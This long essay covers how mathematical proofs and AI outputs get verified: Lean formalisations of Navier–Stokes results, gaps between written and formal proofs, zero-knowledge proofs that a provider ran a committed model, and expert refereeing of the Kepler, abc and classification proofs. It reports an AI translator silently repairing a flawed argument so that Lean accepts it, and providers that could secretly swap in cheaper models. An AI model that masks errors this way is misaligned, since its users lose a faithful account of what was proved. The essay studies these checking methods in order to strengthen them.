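Specialists also wanted to know whether a fluid can form a singularity without an external force. Many mathematicians regard this unforced version as the real problem, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). Fefferman made a similar point about walls when he told Quanta that a container may be responsible for a singularity that forms inside it, whereas in unbounded space "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

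In November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved with heavy use of AI that the unforced equations can break down too, and they released a Lean version. This result is stronger than OpenAI's. A breakdown without any force refutes A, or B if the fluid repeats like tiles. It also proves C or D, since a force of zero is smooth. The pair first computed an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that experts had expected this strategy might work.

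Someone who reviews either Lean theorem therefore has to check whether f is zero or merely smooth, and how "smooth" is defined, including every definition it depends on. They also have to check the conditions on energy and on how fast the starting velocity fades at great distances. The official text also contained an omission, which its errata correct by adding that in the tiled versions the pressure must repeat as well as the velocity. Someone who translated the uncorrected text exactly would have formalised a slightly different problem.

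### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof do not always follow the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares them at two points and finds different estimates at both.

One estimate concerns a function F that repeats in both directions of a two-dimensional space. The proof has to invert an operation N on F and bound the first m derivatives of the result. This is easier when F is written as a sum of waves with frequencies k, because inverting N then means dividing each wave by a number, which may be as small as a constant over 1 + |k|. In the worst case, the division multiplies a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m more. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so the terms of the final sum shrink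 at least as fast as 1/|k|³. Such a sum is finite in two dimensions whenever the power is greater than 2, so the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power 4, so it needs m + 5.

The other estimate limits the effect of pressure in a proof that two solutions must be the same. The written version cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean version instead uses a simpler property of the same operators, probably because it was easier to formalise. Its final bound contains a quantity that the written bound does not have.

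Differences like these are to be expected when an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, because nothing in the process rewards keeping the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

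The mismatch does not put OpenAI's theorem in doubt, because the Lean proof establishes C and D by its own argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. But Lean has not checked the written version of these two estimates, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the one with m + 4 derivatives has to verify it by hand, as does anyone who reads the paper to learn why the fluid breaks down.

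Eigner and colleagues call a formal version statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, with the same objects, conditions and conclusion. They call it argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs a statement-faithful version.

Some results have no written argument to compare. On the same day as the unforced proof, Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers and related patterns. An internal AI model had generated the proof entirely in Lean. Tao calls the proof enormous and expects mathematicians will need some time to digest it. Until they extract the argument, they can use the theorem but learn little from its proof.

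### Can software compare the two?

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example defines a number n as the smallest one for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation always has a solution, n does not exist, and a faithful translator should stop. But Lean's library returns 0 when asked for the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers, so a translation can compile as though n existed. To avoid this error in every case, a translator would have to decide whether such equations have solutions, and no algorithm can do that.

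This result rules out a program that succeeds on every possible text, but most theorems do not depend on definitions like this one, and human translators have no general method for such cases either. The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that matches the definitions and theorems in a paper to a Lean project and reports which ones the project really covers. On 98 items from three projects, it was right about 92% of the time with either of two models. That is accurate enough to help find gaps, but an 8% error rate is too high for checking a paper's main theorem.

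A larger project, Meta's translation of 26 textbooks into Lean, went badly wrong. Meta announced the translation in spring 2026, reporting about 45,000 verified declarations, and had relied mainly on AI systems to judge whether it was faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then inspected the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

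*M2F* (2026), on another system for translating textbooks, uses AI reviewers to sort statements but lets only people approve them, because the models that write statements and the models that review them may make the same mistakes. People audited every theorem the system then had to prove and found none that needed changing. They kept no record for each statement, so an outsider cannot tell how closely they looked.

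### Agreeing on the statement first

Settling the statement before anyone has a proof is safer, because nobody yet gains from an easier version. Comparator can then test any submitted proof against the agreed text. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) supplies some such statements, giving Lean versions of main theorems from papers in a leading journal without their proofs. An AI system reviewed each statement for subtle errors, including errors in the definitions.

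But the flawed Navier–Stokes statement was also public before anyone had a proof, and it came from a repository that looked official. Publishing a statement early protects people only if someone competent has examined it. Rute proposed writing a correct version for a more established project, either Mathlib or Formal Conjectures.

Reviewers can test a statement as well as read it. Olšák did this by trying to prove something absurd from the definitions, and an AI prover can now make many such attempts with little effort. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes without a condition that should matter, it never used that condition, and the statement may not mean what its author thinks.

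*ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, separates reviewing the statement from checking the proof. Software confirms that the proof is complete, and a person compares the statement with its source. A theorem with an extra hypothesis earns no credit for the original claim unless its authors openly present it as a special case.

Shared definitions reduce how much a reviewer has to read. If a theorem uses Mathlib's definition of a derivative, the reviewer can rely on the many people who have already proved things with it and would probably have noticed if it behaved strangely. But a mistake in a shared definition affects every theorem that depends on it. Reviewers also have to know the library's conventions, such as Mathlib's rule that division by zero gives zero.

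### How many people can review a statement

How many people can check a formal statement depends far more on its definitions than on the length of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues note that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. But the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who can read basic Lean can check that it is right.

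A reviewer of the Navier–Stokes statement needs to know both Lean and the mathematics of fluids. More than a dozen people joined the January thread, but few showed that they knew both. Skrivan said that Navier–Stokes was the only problem in the repository he could reasonably judge. Olšák, who wrote the proofs that exposed the flaws, said he did not know much about the subject, and Rute said it was not his field. Others may have been qualified and kept quiet, so the thread is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the people qualified to review a typical research theorem could number in the dozens, while millions could run the kernel.

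People without the full expertise can still catch some errors, as Olšák did, because an impossible condition is a mistake in logic whatever the subject. They are much less likely to notice that a force should have been zero, or that an estimate needs one more derivative. Once a few specialists have approved a statement, anyone can test a new proof against it without consulting them again. For a famous problem, volunteers will check the statement within days. But OpenAI's October release contained Lean versions of well over a hundred less famous results, and each of those statements needs a qualified reader too.

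## Zero-knowledge proofs and whom they convince

Anyone who doubts OpenAI's theorem can download the complete Lean proof. AI companies are far less willing to publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A customer who sends questions to a commercial model therefore cannot directly tell which model answered. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that a provider could deceive its users by running a smaller model to save money.

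With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider could show that it used the right model while keeping the weights secret. The prover has some hidden data, and the verifier wants to know whether a claim about that data is true. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. Like most practical systems, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires soundness only against provers with realistic computing power. The verifier must also learn nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true.

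### A proof with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol from 1989 shows how this is possible. It replaces each product with its remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 23, 16 × 2 = 32 becomes 9. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because the cycle has 11 steps, adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result.

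Alice has a secret number, x = 7, and publishes y = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. She wants to convince Bob that she knows x without telling him what it is. Bob could find x here by trying each possible value, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find x on an ordinary computer. Alice picks a random number, r = 3, and sends Bob t = 2³ mod 23 = 8. Bob replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say c = 5. Alice computes r + cx = 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, subtracts multiples of 11 to get s = 5, and sends s to Bob.

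Bob then checks whether 2^s equals t × y^c. The left side is 2⁵ = 9. The right side is 8 × 13⁵ = 8 × 4 = 32, which is also 9, so he accepts. An honest Alice always passes, because 2^(r + cx) equals 2^r × (2^x)^c.

Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same t can compute Alice's secret, x. Suppose that Bob had sent the challenge 2 after the same t. Alice would have answered 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, or 6 after subtracting 11. Her two answers differ by 5 − 6 = −1 and the challenges by 5 − 2 = 3, so 3x must equal −1, up to multiples of 11, and only x = 7 fits. A cheat who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for at most one of the 11 challenges, and real systems have so many that a lucky guess is practically impossible.

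Bob can also write down a conversation that passes the check, without talking to Alice. He chooses c = 5 and s = 4 first, then works backwards to find t = 2⁴ / 13⁵ = 16 / 4 = 4.

| | Real conversation | Bob's forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Order of choices | t, then c, then s | c and s, then t |
| t | 8 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 5 |
| s | 5 | 4 |
| 2^s | 9 | 16 |
| t × y^c | 8 × 4 = 32, or 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

If Bob picks his challenges at random, each possible set of numbers appears as often in forged conversations as in real ones. He could have produced such a conversation alone, so he can't have learned anything about x from the real one. Cryptographers use this kind of argument to prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge.

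For the same reason, the record is useless to a third person, Carol. Bob knows that he chose 5 only after Alice had sent him 8, but Carol can't tell the order from the three numbers. Easwaran's printed primality test had the same weakness. Even a film of the exchange wouldn't help much, since Alice and Bob could have agreed on the challenge beforehand.

### Letting a hash choose the challenge

Carol would be convinced if she knew that nobody could have chosen c before t. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed guaranteeing this with a hash function, a public program that turns any text into a number that looks random. Alice computes c herself by hashing t together with her public key and whatever else defines the claim. She then publishes t and s, so Carol can recompute c and run the same check as Bob.

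Bob's forgery now fails unless the hash of his t equals the 5 he started with. He learns t only at the end, so its hash will probably be some other number. With 11 possible challenges he would need about 11 attempts to find a match, but with 2^128 he would never finish. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method in a much longer proof about AI training, computing each challenge from all earlier commitments and public messages.

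The method's weakness is that Alice can now practise in private. If she dislikes a challenge, she can change t and hash again, whereas Bob would have noticed if she kept starting over. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for this in a system that checks random samples of a model's computation. If half of the computation in a group is wrong, a random sample misses the problem half the time, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. But a provider that could redo the hash 2^64 times would raise its chance of success to about 2^−41. The system therefore takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. In another mode, an outsider supplies the random seed, so the provider gets far fewer attempts. That mode needs only 153 samples, though it also tolerates a higher chance of error.

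### Proofs for one reader

A prover, Alice, may want to convince Bob without convincing a third party, Carol. Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced designated-verifier proofs for this purpose in 1996. Alice proves that either her claim is true or she knows Bob's secret key. Bob knows he has kept his key secret, so he concludes that her claim is true.

One such proof combines a real Schnorr conversation with a forged one. Suppose Bob's secret is 4, so his public key is 2⁴ = 16. Alice forges a conversation about Bob's key with the challenge 3 and the answer 2, which gives t = 2² / 16³ = 2. For her own key she uses t = 8, as before. She hashes the two values of t together, and the two challenges must add up to the hash. If the hash is 8, her own challenge must be 8 − 3 = 5, which she can answer because she knows x. She couldn't have forged both conversations, because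 she would have had to choose both challenges before she knew what they had to add up to.

Bob could do the reverse, forging the half about Alice's key and answering honestly for his own. The finished proofs look alike, so Carol can't tell whether Alice or Bob wrote a given proof.

This is useful in elections, where an authority might want to assure a voter that it recorded her vote correctly without giving her a receipt that she could show to someone who had paid for the vote. An AI company could also prove to a regulator that a secret model had passed a test, without handing over evidence that would convince a competitor if it leaked. The public would then have only the regulator's word that the model had passed. The protection depends on Bob being able to use his key. If he can show that a locked device holds it and that he has never been able to use it, Carol knows that he didn't forge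 the proof.

### When everyone relies on a few strangers

Some proof systems cannot be used until somebody generates a set of public numbers from a secret. This step is called a trusted setup, because anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs of false claims.

Developers reduce the danger by having several people each contribute part of the secret. In the small number system above, suppose the first participant picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The second picks 5 and publishes 8⁵ = 16, and the third picks 2 and publishes 16² = 3. The combined secret is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, which becomes 8 after subtracting multiples of 11, and 2⁸ = 3 in this system. With realistic numbers, nobody can find the combined secret without every part, so a single participant can protect everybody by deleting theirs.

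Anyone can later run the check, but its result can be trusted only if at least one person in that small group was honest. If they all colluded, they could forge a proof that passes just as a real one does, so the check can't reveal the collusion.

Proof systems differ in how often they need such a ceremony. Groth16, which is widely used, requires a new one for each kind of computation, whereas PLONK can reuse one setup for many (Wang, 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*). Others need none, including the system that *NanoZK*, by a different Wang (2026), uses for language models.

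### Proving which model answered

A provider that wants to prove which model it used first publishes a commitment to the weights. It can make the commitment by hashing the weights in blocks, then hashing the results in pairs until one short value remains. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights turn that prompt into that answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check it.

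To make the proof, the provider must express the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), which is relatively easy to express this way. Exponentials and similar functions are harder, so the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct values.

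Random challenges keep the work manageable. ZK-DeepSeek, the system in Wang's 2025 paper, combines all the entries of a matrix product into one polynomial in z and tests it at a random value of z. If any entry is wrong, the polynomial is different, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values of z. One product in Wang's tests has 24 × 512 = 12,288 entries, so a wrong result would pass at no more than 12,287 values, out of more than 10^75. By the paper's formulas, this method reduces the number of equations for that product from about 88 million to about 4 million.

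The table lists the resources that several systems require. The figures for zkLLM, an early system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which used zkLLM as a baseline. The figures for ZK-DeepSeek, NanoZK and FlashProve-Next come from the papers that introduced them, and the zkGPT proof size comes from the NanoZK paper. The rest are from Xia and colleagues' survey.

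| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 s | 101 kB | — |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 57 hours for one matrix product | 32–36 kB | About 0.3 s |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million | About 14 minutes (projected) | About 83 kB | About 6 minutes, or 30 s on 12 threads (projected) |
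| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million; Gemma 3, 270 million | 1 minute for up to 174 or 86 tokens | — | 1–3.7 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MiB | About 10 ms for a proof of this size |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 s for 53 tokens | 4.4–7.9 MiB | — |

These numbers allow only rough comparisons because the researchers used different hardware and security levels. The proofs also cover different amounts of work. zkLLM and zkGPT prove a single pass through the model, while DeepProve proves a whole generated answer, which takes many passes. FlashProve-Next checks only samples. ZK-DeepSeek gives times only for separate parts of the model, and the slowest part, one of the model's many matrix products, took more than two days on a workstation.

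Even so, proving times have fallen quickly. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 185 times faster than ZKML, which was published the year before. According to the NanoZK paper, ZKML needed 67 minutes for GPT-2. *Sable* (2026) compares later systems by proving time per parameter and token. zkLLM needed 30.2 trillionths of a second, and Anthropic's FlashProve needs 0.56, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. FlashProve ran on newer hardware, which accounts for some of the difference.

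The Attestable figure of 53 tokens a second stands out because it is fast enough for ordinary conversation, but Xia and colleagues took it from a vendor's blog post. *Sable* gives some reason to think such speeds are possible. Its proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters work out at roughly 15 to 25 milliseconds per token, though it doesn't yet hide the weights.

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could protect customers against routing services that swap models, or attackers who tamper with answers in transit. They might also help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of running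 the model. Song gives a similar figure, 71 to 93 times, but it is relative only to the time the model takes to read the prompt.

Few customers would pay that for every answer, but they may not need to. If a provider had to prove one answer in a thousand, proving would add less than a tenth to the time its machines spend reading prompts. If a provider cheated often, a customer would soon ask for a proof it couldn't produce. For this to work, the customer has to choose which answers to test after receiving them, as Bob chose his challenge after receiving t. Other people would again have to take the customer's word that the choice was random, unless it came from a hash or a public source of random numbers.

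### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced this output from this input, not that the output is true. Dangerous medical advice can come with a valid proof, and so can the output of a model that its developer trained to deceive people. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs for the scores that reward models give to other models' answers, but explicitly does not claim to prove that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

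Customers also need to know that the commitment is to the model the provider advertises. According to the NanoZK paper, a verifier learns only that some weights consistent with the commitment turn the input into the output. A provider could commit to a cheap model, sell it under the name of an expensive one, and give a valid proof for every answer. If the expensive model's weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment for them and detect the substitution. If they are secret, customers need other evidence about the committed model, such as its results on a test.

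The model in a proof can differ slightly from the one a company runs. Companies run their models with floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, while most proof systems use integers. ZK-DeepSeek, for instance, converts the original 680 GB of weights into 2.5 TB of integers. Liao, Xi and colleagues found that their converted reward models agreed with the originals on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. The difference is usually harmless, but strictly speaking the proof is about the converted model, just as a Lean proof is about a theorem's formal statement rather than its English version.

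Song argues that this gap can also hurt honest providers. When the converted model would have chosen a different word than the real model did, the provider can't prove its answer. If it refuses to supply a proof, the refusal reveals something about the hidden calculation. FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking the original calculation and allowing a limited rounding error at each step.

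But under its default settings, FlashProve-Next also lets a provider skip just under half of the computation in a group, or replace just under half of the words in every answer, and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much work. A customer who sees only that a proof passed could easily assume a stronger guarantee than the system offers.

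A proof may also contain too little information about the request. Liao, Xi and colleagues took an ordinary proof that a model had produced a score and made six kinds of changes to the surrounding information, such as the request and model version the score belongs to. The proof remained valid every time. Their own system ties these details to the proof and rejects the changes. An auditor with the full package can check everything in two to five seconds, but the short public version, which a program on a blockchain can check, covers only part of it.

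### Proofs about training

Companies could in principle prove how they trained a model, as well as which model produced an answer. Liao, Wang and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model for a particular task. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, while verification took less than four seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps on the smaller model would take about two weeks, not counting the time to make the commitments.

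Confidential-DPproof, an earlier system, uses an interactive proof to certify that a developer followed a training procedure that protects the privacy of people in the training data. Liang and colleagues report that its auditor had to stay online for 100 hours, even for a very small model, and that the process left no proof for anyone else to check.

Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the finished model before an auditor chooses texts to test it on. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. This avoids having to prove the training itself. By adding up measured times for the main operations, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and that verification takes under half a second.

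This order prevents the developer from preparing the model for the test. Anyone can later check the proof of the score, but as with Schnorr's protocol, only the auditor knows in what order things happened. Outsiders have to trust that the auditor didn't show the developer the texts in advance. Even the auditor learns only how the model did on one test, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

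Governments have a different reason to be interested. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules for the most powerful models often depend on how much computing went into training them, and that regulators rely on companies to report the amount. A proof of training could replace those reports, but the researchers note that, according to recent governance analyses, it is impractical for the largest models at present.

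### How these proofs go wrong

The standard argument that Fiat–Shamir proofs are sound treats the hash as a perfectly random function. A real hash is a short program that anyone can read, and cryptographers had long known how to design artificial protocols in which a cheating prover can exploit this difference. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the same difference could break a standard protocol used in practice. For any choice of hash function, they could write a computation for which a prover can get a false result accepted. Roughly, the computation includes the hash function itself, so the prover can have it compute the challenge in advance.

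The protocol they attacked uses a method called GKR, and Xia and colleagues place most provers for large language models in the same broad family. The attack needs a specially written computation, and an ordinary language model isn't one, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can forge those proofs. But the three cryptographers also showed how to rewrite any computation so that it gives the same results but is vulnerable to the attack. So someone has to read how the program is written, because knowing what it is supposed to compute isn't enough for a verifier.

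Most known bugs are simpler. Surveys of flaws in deployed systems, including one by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues in 2024, find that developers most often go wrong when they translate a computation into equations, usually by leaving out a condition. To divide a number by n, for example, ZK-DeepSeek finds a quotient Q and a remainder R such that the number equals Q × n + R and R is smaller than n. For 17 divided by 5, Q = 3 and R = 2. If a programmer forgot to require that R be smaller than 5, a cheating prover could use Q = 1 and R = 12, because 1 × 5 + 12 also equals 17. Wang's equations include this condition. A system without it would still accept every honest proof, so a developer who tested only honest proofs would not notice that it was missing.

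Developers can also hash too little. If Alice's challenge depends on t but not on her public key, a cheat can choose t and s, compute the challenge, and then solve for a public key that makes the check succeed, even though she doesn't know the matching secret. In 2012 David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi described a mistake of this kind in Helios, an online voting system.

### Who can audit the system

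Most of these proofs take at most a few seconds to check, and running the check requires almost no skill. Finding a missing condition is much harder. An auditor has to understand the cryptography, know what the model is supposed to compute, and follow how the developers translated that computation into conditions the proof checks. Probably only a few specialists can do this for a large language model, and they need to see the code. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code, and Song's code and the code for ZK-DeepSeek are also public.

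Proof assistants can take over some of this work. Song formalised parts of FlashProve-Next, including the main soundness argument, in 28 Lean files with no unfinished proofs. Anthropic presents formal verification as a reason to trust FlashProve, but someone who knows both Lean and cryptography still has to confirm that the theorems describe the program that customers run. Song's formal work also leaves open whether the newest version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge.

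A bug in one of these systems is also harder to recover from than a bug in Lean, where anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. A zero-knowledge proof leaves out the weights and intermediate results, so if its equations lacked a condition, outsiders can't test the old answer against the corrected equations. Only the provider can make a new proof, and only if it still has the old model and is willing to use it.

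## Checks that need rare expertise

Most mathematics and science is still presented as written argument. A reader can have the full text and be unable to tell whether it is right, because following it takes years of training in one narrow field. The few people with that training must also be willing to set aside their own work for months to check it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduces the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 local patterns, then uses a computer to show that none of them is denser than the pyramid. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

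The *Annals of Mathematics* sent Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years, he reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

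The 99% expressed the referees' confidence, and nobody could calculate it from the proof. To be more certain, another mathematician would have had to repeat four years of work that twelve specialists had just abandoned. Refereeing had gone better for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was hard but did not depend on gigabytes of calculation. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that the 1993 version contained an error, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor, and that the final proof of about 129 pages took months to verify.

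Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project in 2003 to rewrite the proof so that the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle could check it. He expected this to take about twenty years, but his team finished in 2014. Checking one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. During the project, the team also published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof.

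Hales led the check of his own proof, which would disqualify a referee. This did little harm because the proof assistants' kernels checked whether each step was valid. Readers still had to confirm that the list of patterns checked in Isabelle matched the list assumed in the final HOL Light theorem.

### The abc conjecture

Hales's referees at least agreed on what his argument was. Specialists have never managed that with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

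The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It relates c to the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 5, 3 and 2, and their product is 30. Here c is slightly larger than the product, which is unusual. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

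In 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers. They total around 500 pages and use a theory and vocabulary he developed himself. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto in March 2018 and left convinced that the proof had a gap they could not see how to close. They located the gap in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. According to the mathematics wiki nLab, the abc conjecture would follow if that corollary were true.

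Mochizuki's proof uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, including the real numbers, and compares sizes measured in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently makes the measurements disagree by factors of 1, 4, 9 and so on. Mochizuki answered that his theory allows a certain blurring, within which the disagreement vanishes. Scholze and Stix replied that this would require so much blurring that the final inequality would be useless. Mochizuki also objected that they had treated the copies as interchangeable, when his theory depends on keeping them distinct.

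The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Peter Woit writes that mathematicians have lost interest and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believes the proof. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that the structures it needs cannot exist. Neither side has accepted Joshi's attempt to repair the proof.

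The two sides also disagree about who is competent to judge. Mochizuki's supporters think anyone who finds a gap has not yet mastered the theory, while his critics think people who have mastered it ought to be able to explain the step to other number theorists. An outsider cannot judge competence by whether someone accepts the proof, because then only its supporters would qualify.

Mochizuki and others now hope that Lean will help. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) reports preliminary work and presents formalisation as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it. His report includes skeletal code for the step from a statement he numbers 3.11.5 to Corollary 3.12. Lean's kernel can confirm that one statement implies another without settling whether the first is true, so the code could shift the dispute to whether 3.11.5 is true. A separate effort at the ZEN Mathematics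 Center in Japan includes Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the formalisation of a theorem for Scholze himself. If they derive the corollary from definitions that both sides accept, the critics will have little left to object to, but if they fail, Mochizuki can say that they too misunderstood the theory.

The abc conjecture may be settled without Mochizuki. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working "heavily heavily" with Claude, had proved abc and solved a long list of other famous problems in number theory, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Hunt (2026) reported the next day in *Levent Alpöge* that the release consisted of 41 Lean files, which state the theorems but have the placeholder `sorry` where the proofs belong. Number theorists could start reviewing the statements at once but had to wait for the proofs. Unless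 the proofs use Mochizuki's argument, they will not show whether it works.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Experts agreed that the classification of finite simple groups was proved, although none of them had checked the whole proof. Finite groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the pieces from which all the others are built. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which other mathematicians filled in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. According to Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015), a team that included Ronald Solomon was part way through rewriting the whole proof by 2015.

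In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the proof, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, along with many typographical errors and missing conditions. Easwaran and Fallis had been right to suspect that the proof contained invalid steps.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice, and its centralizer is the set of elements that commute with it. G is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) does not lie inside O(G). The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the classification of finite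 simple groups needs this result to show that no simple group is missing from the list.

John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, which is tiny for this subject. Axiom's team worked with Solomon and Richard Lyons to prove a new theorem that fills the gap, drawing on Solomon's work from 1976. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true. In this case, experts were right that the theorem was true but wrong to accept its published proof.

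Another team, led from Tsinghua University, formalised four of the component theorems between January and August 2026, in about 994,000 lines of code, according to 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. One of the four, on groups of odd order, had earlier taken fifteen people six years to formalise. The team's system pauses for human input whenever it finds something doubtful in the literature. In the acknowledgements of its paper, *FormaTheoria* (2026), the team thanks Lyons and Solomon, the two experts whom Axiom also consulted.

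Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to 43.1 million lines. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, puts Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, at 2.3 million. If checking time grows in proportion to length, Lean's official kernel would need around ten hours to check the proof, which is possible on a home computer with enough memory. The theorem's statement is harder to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it has to specify 16 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, provide a map of the proof and a page for errata, which group theorists will need if they want to correct the papers they read.

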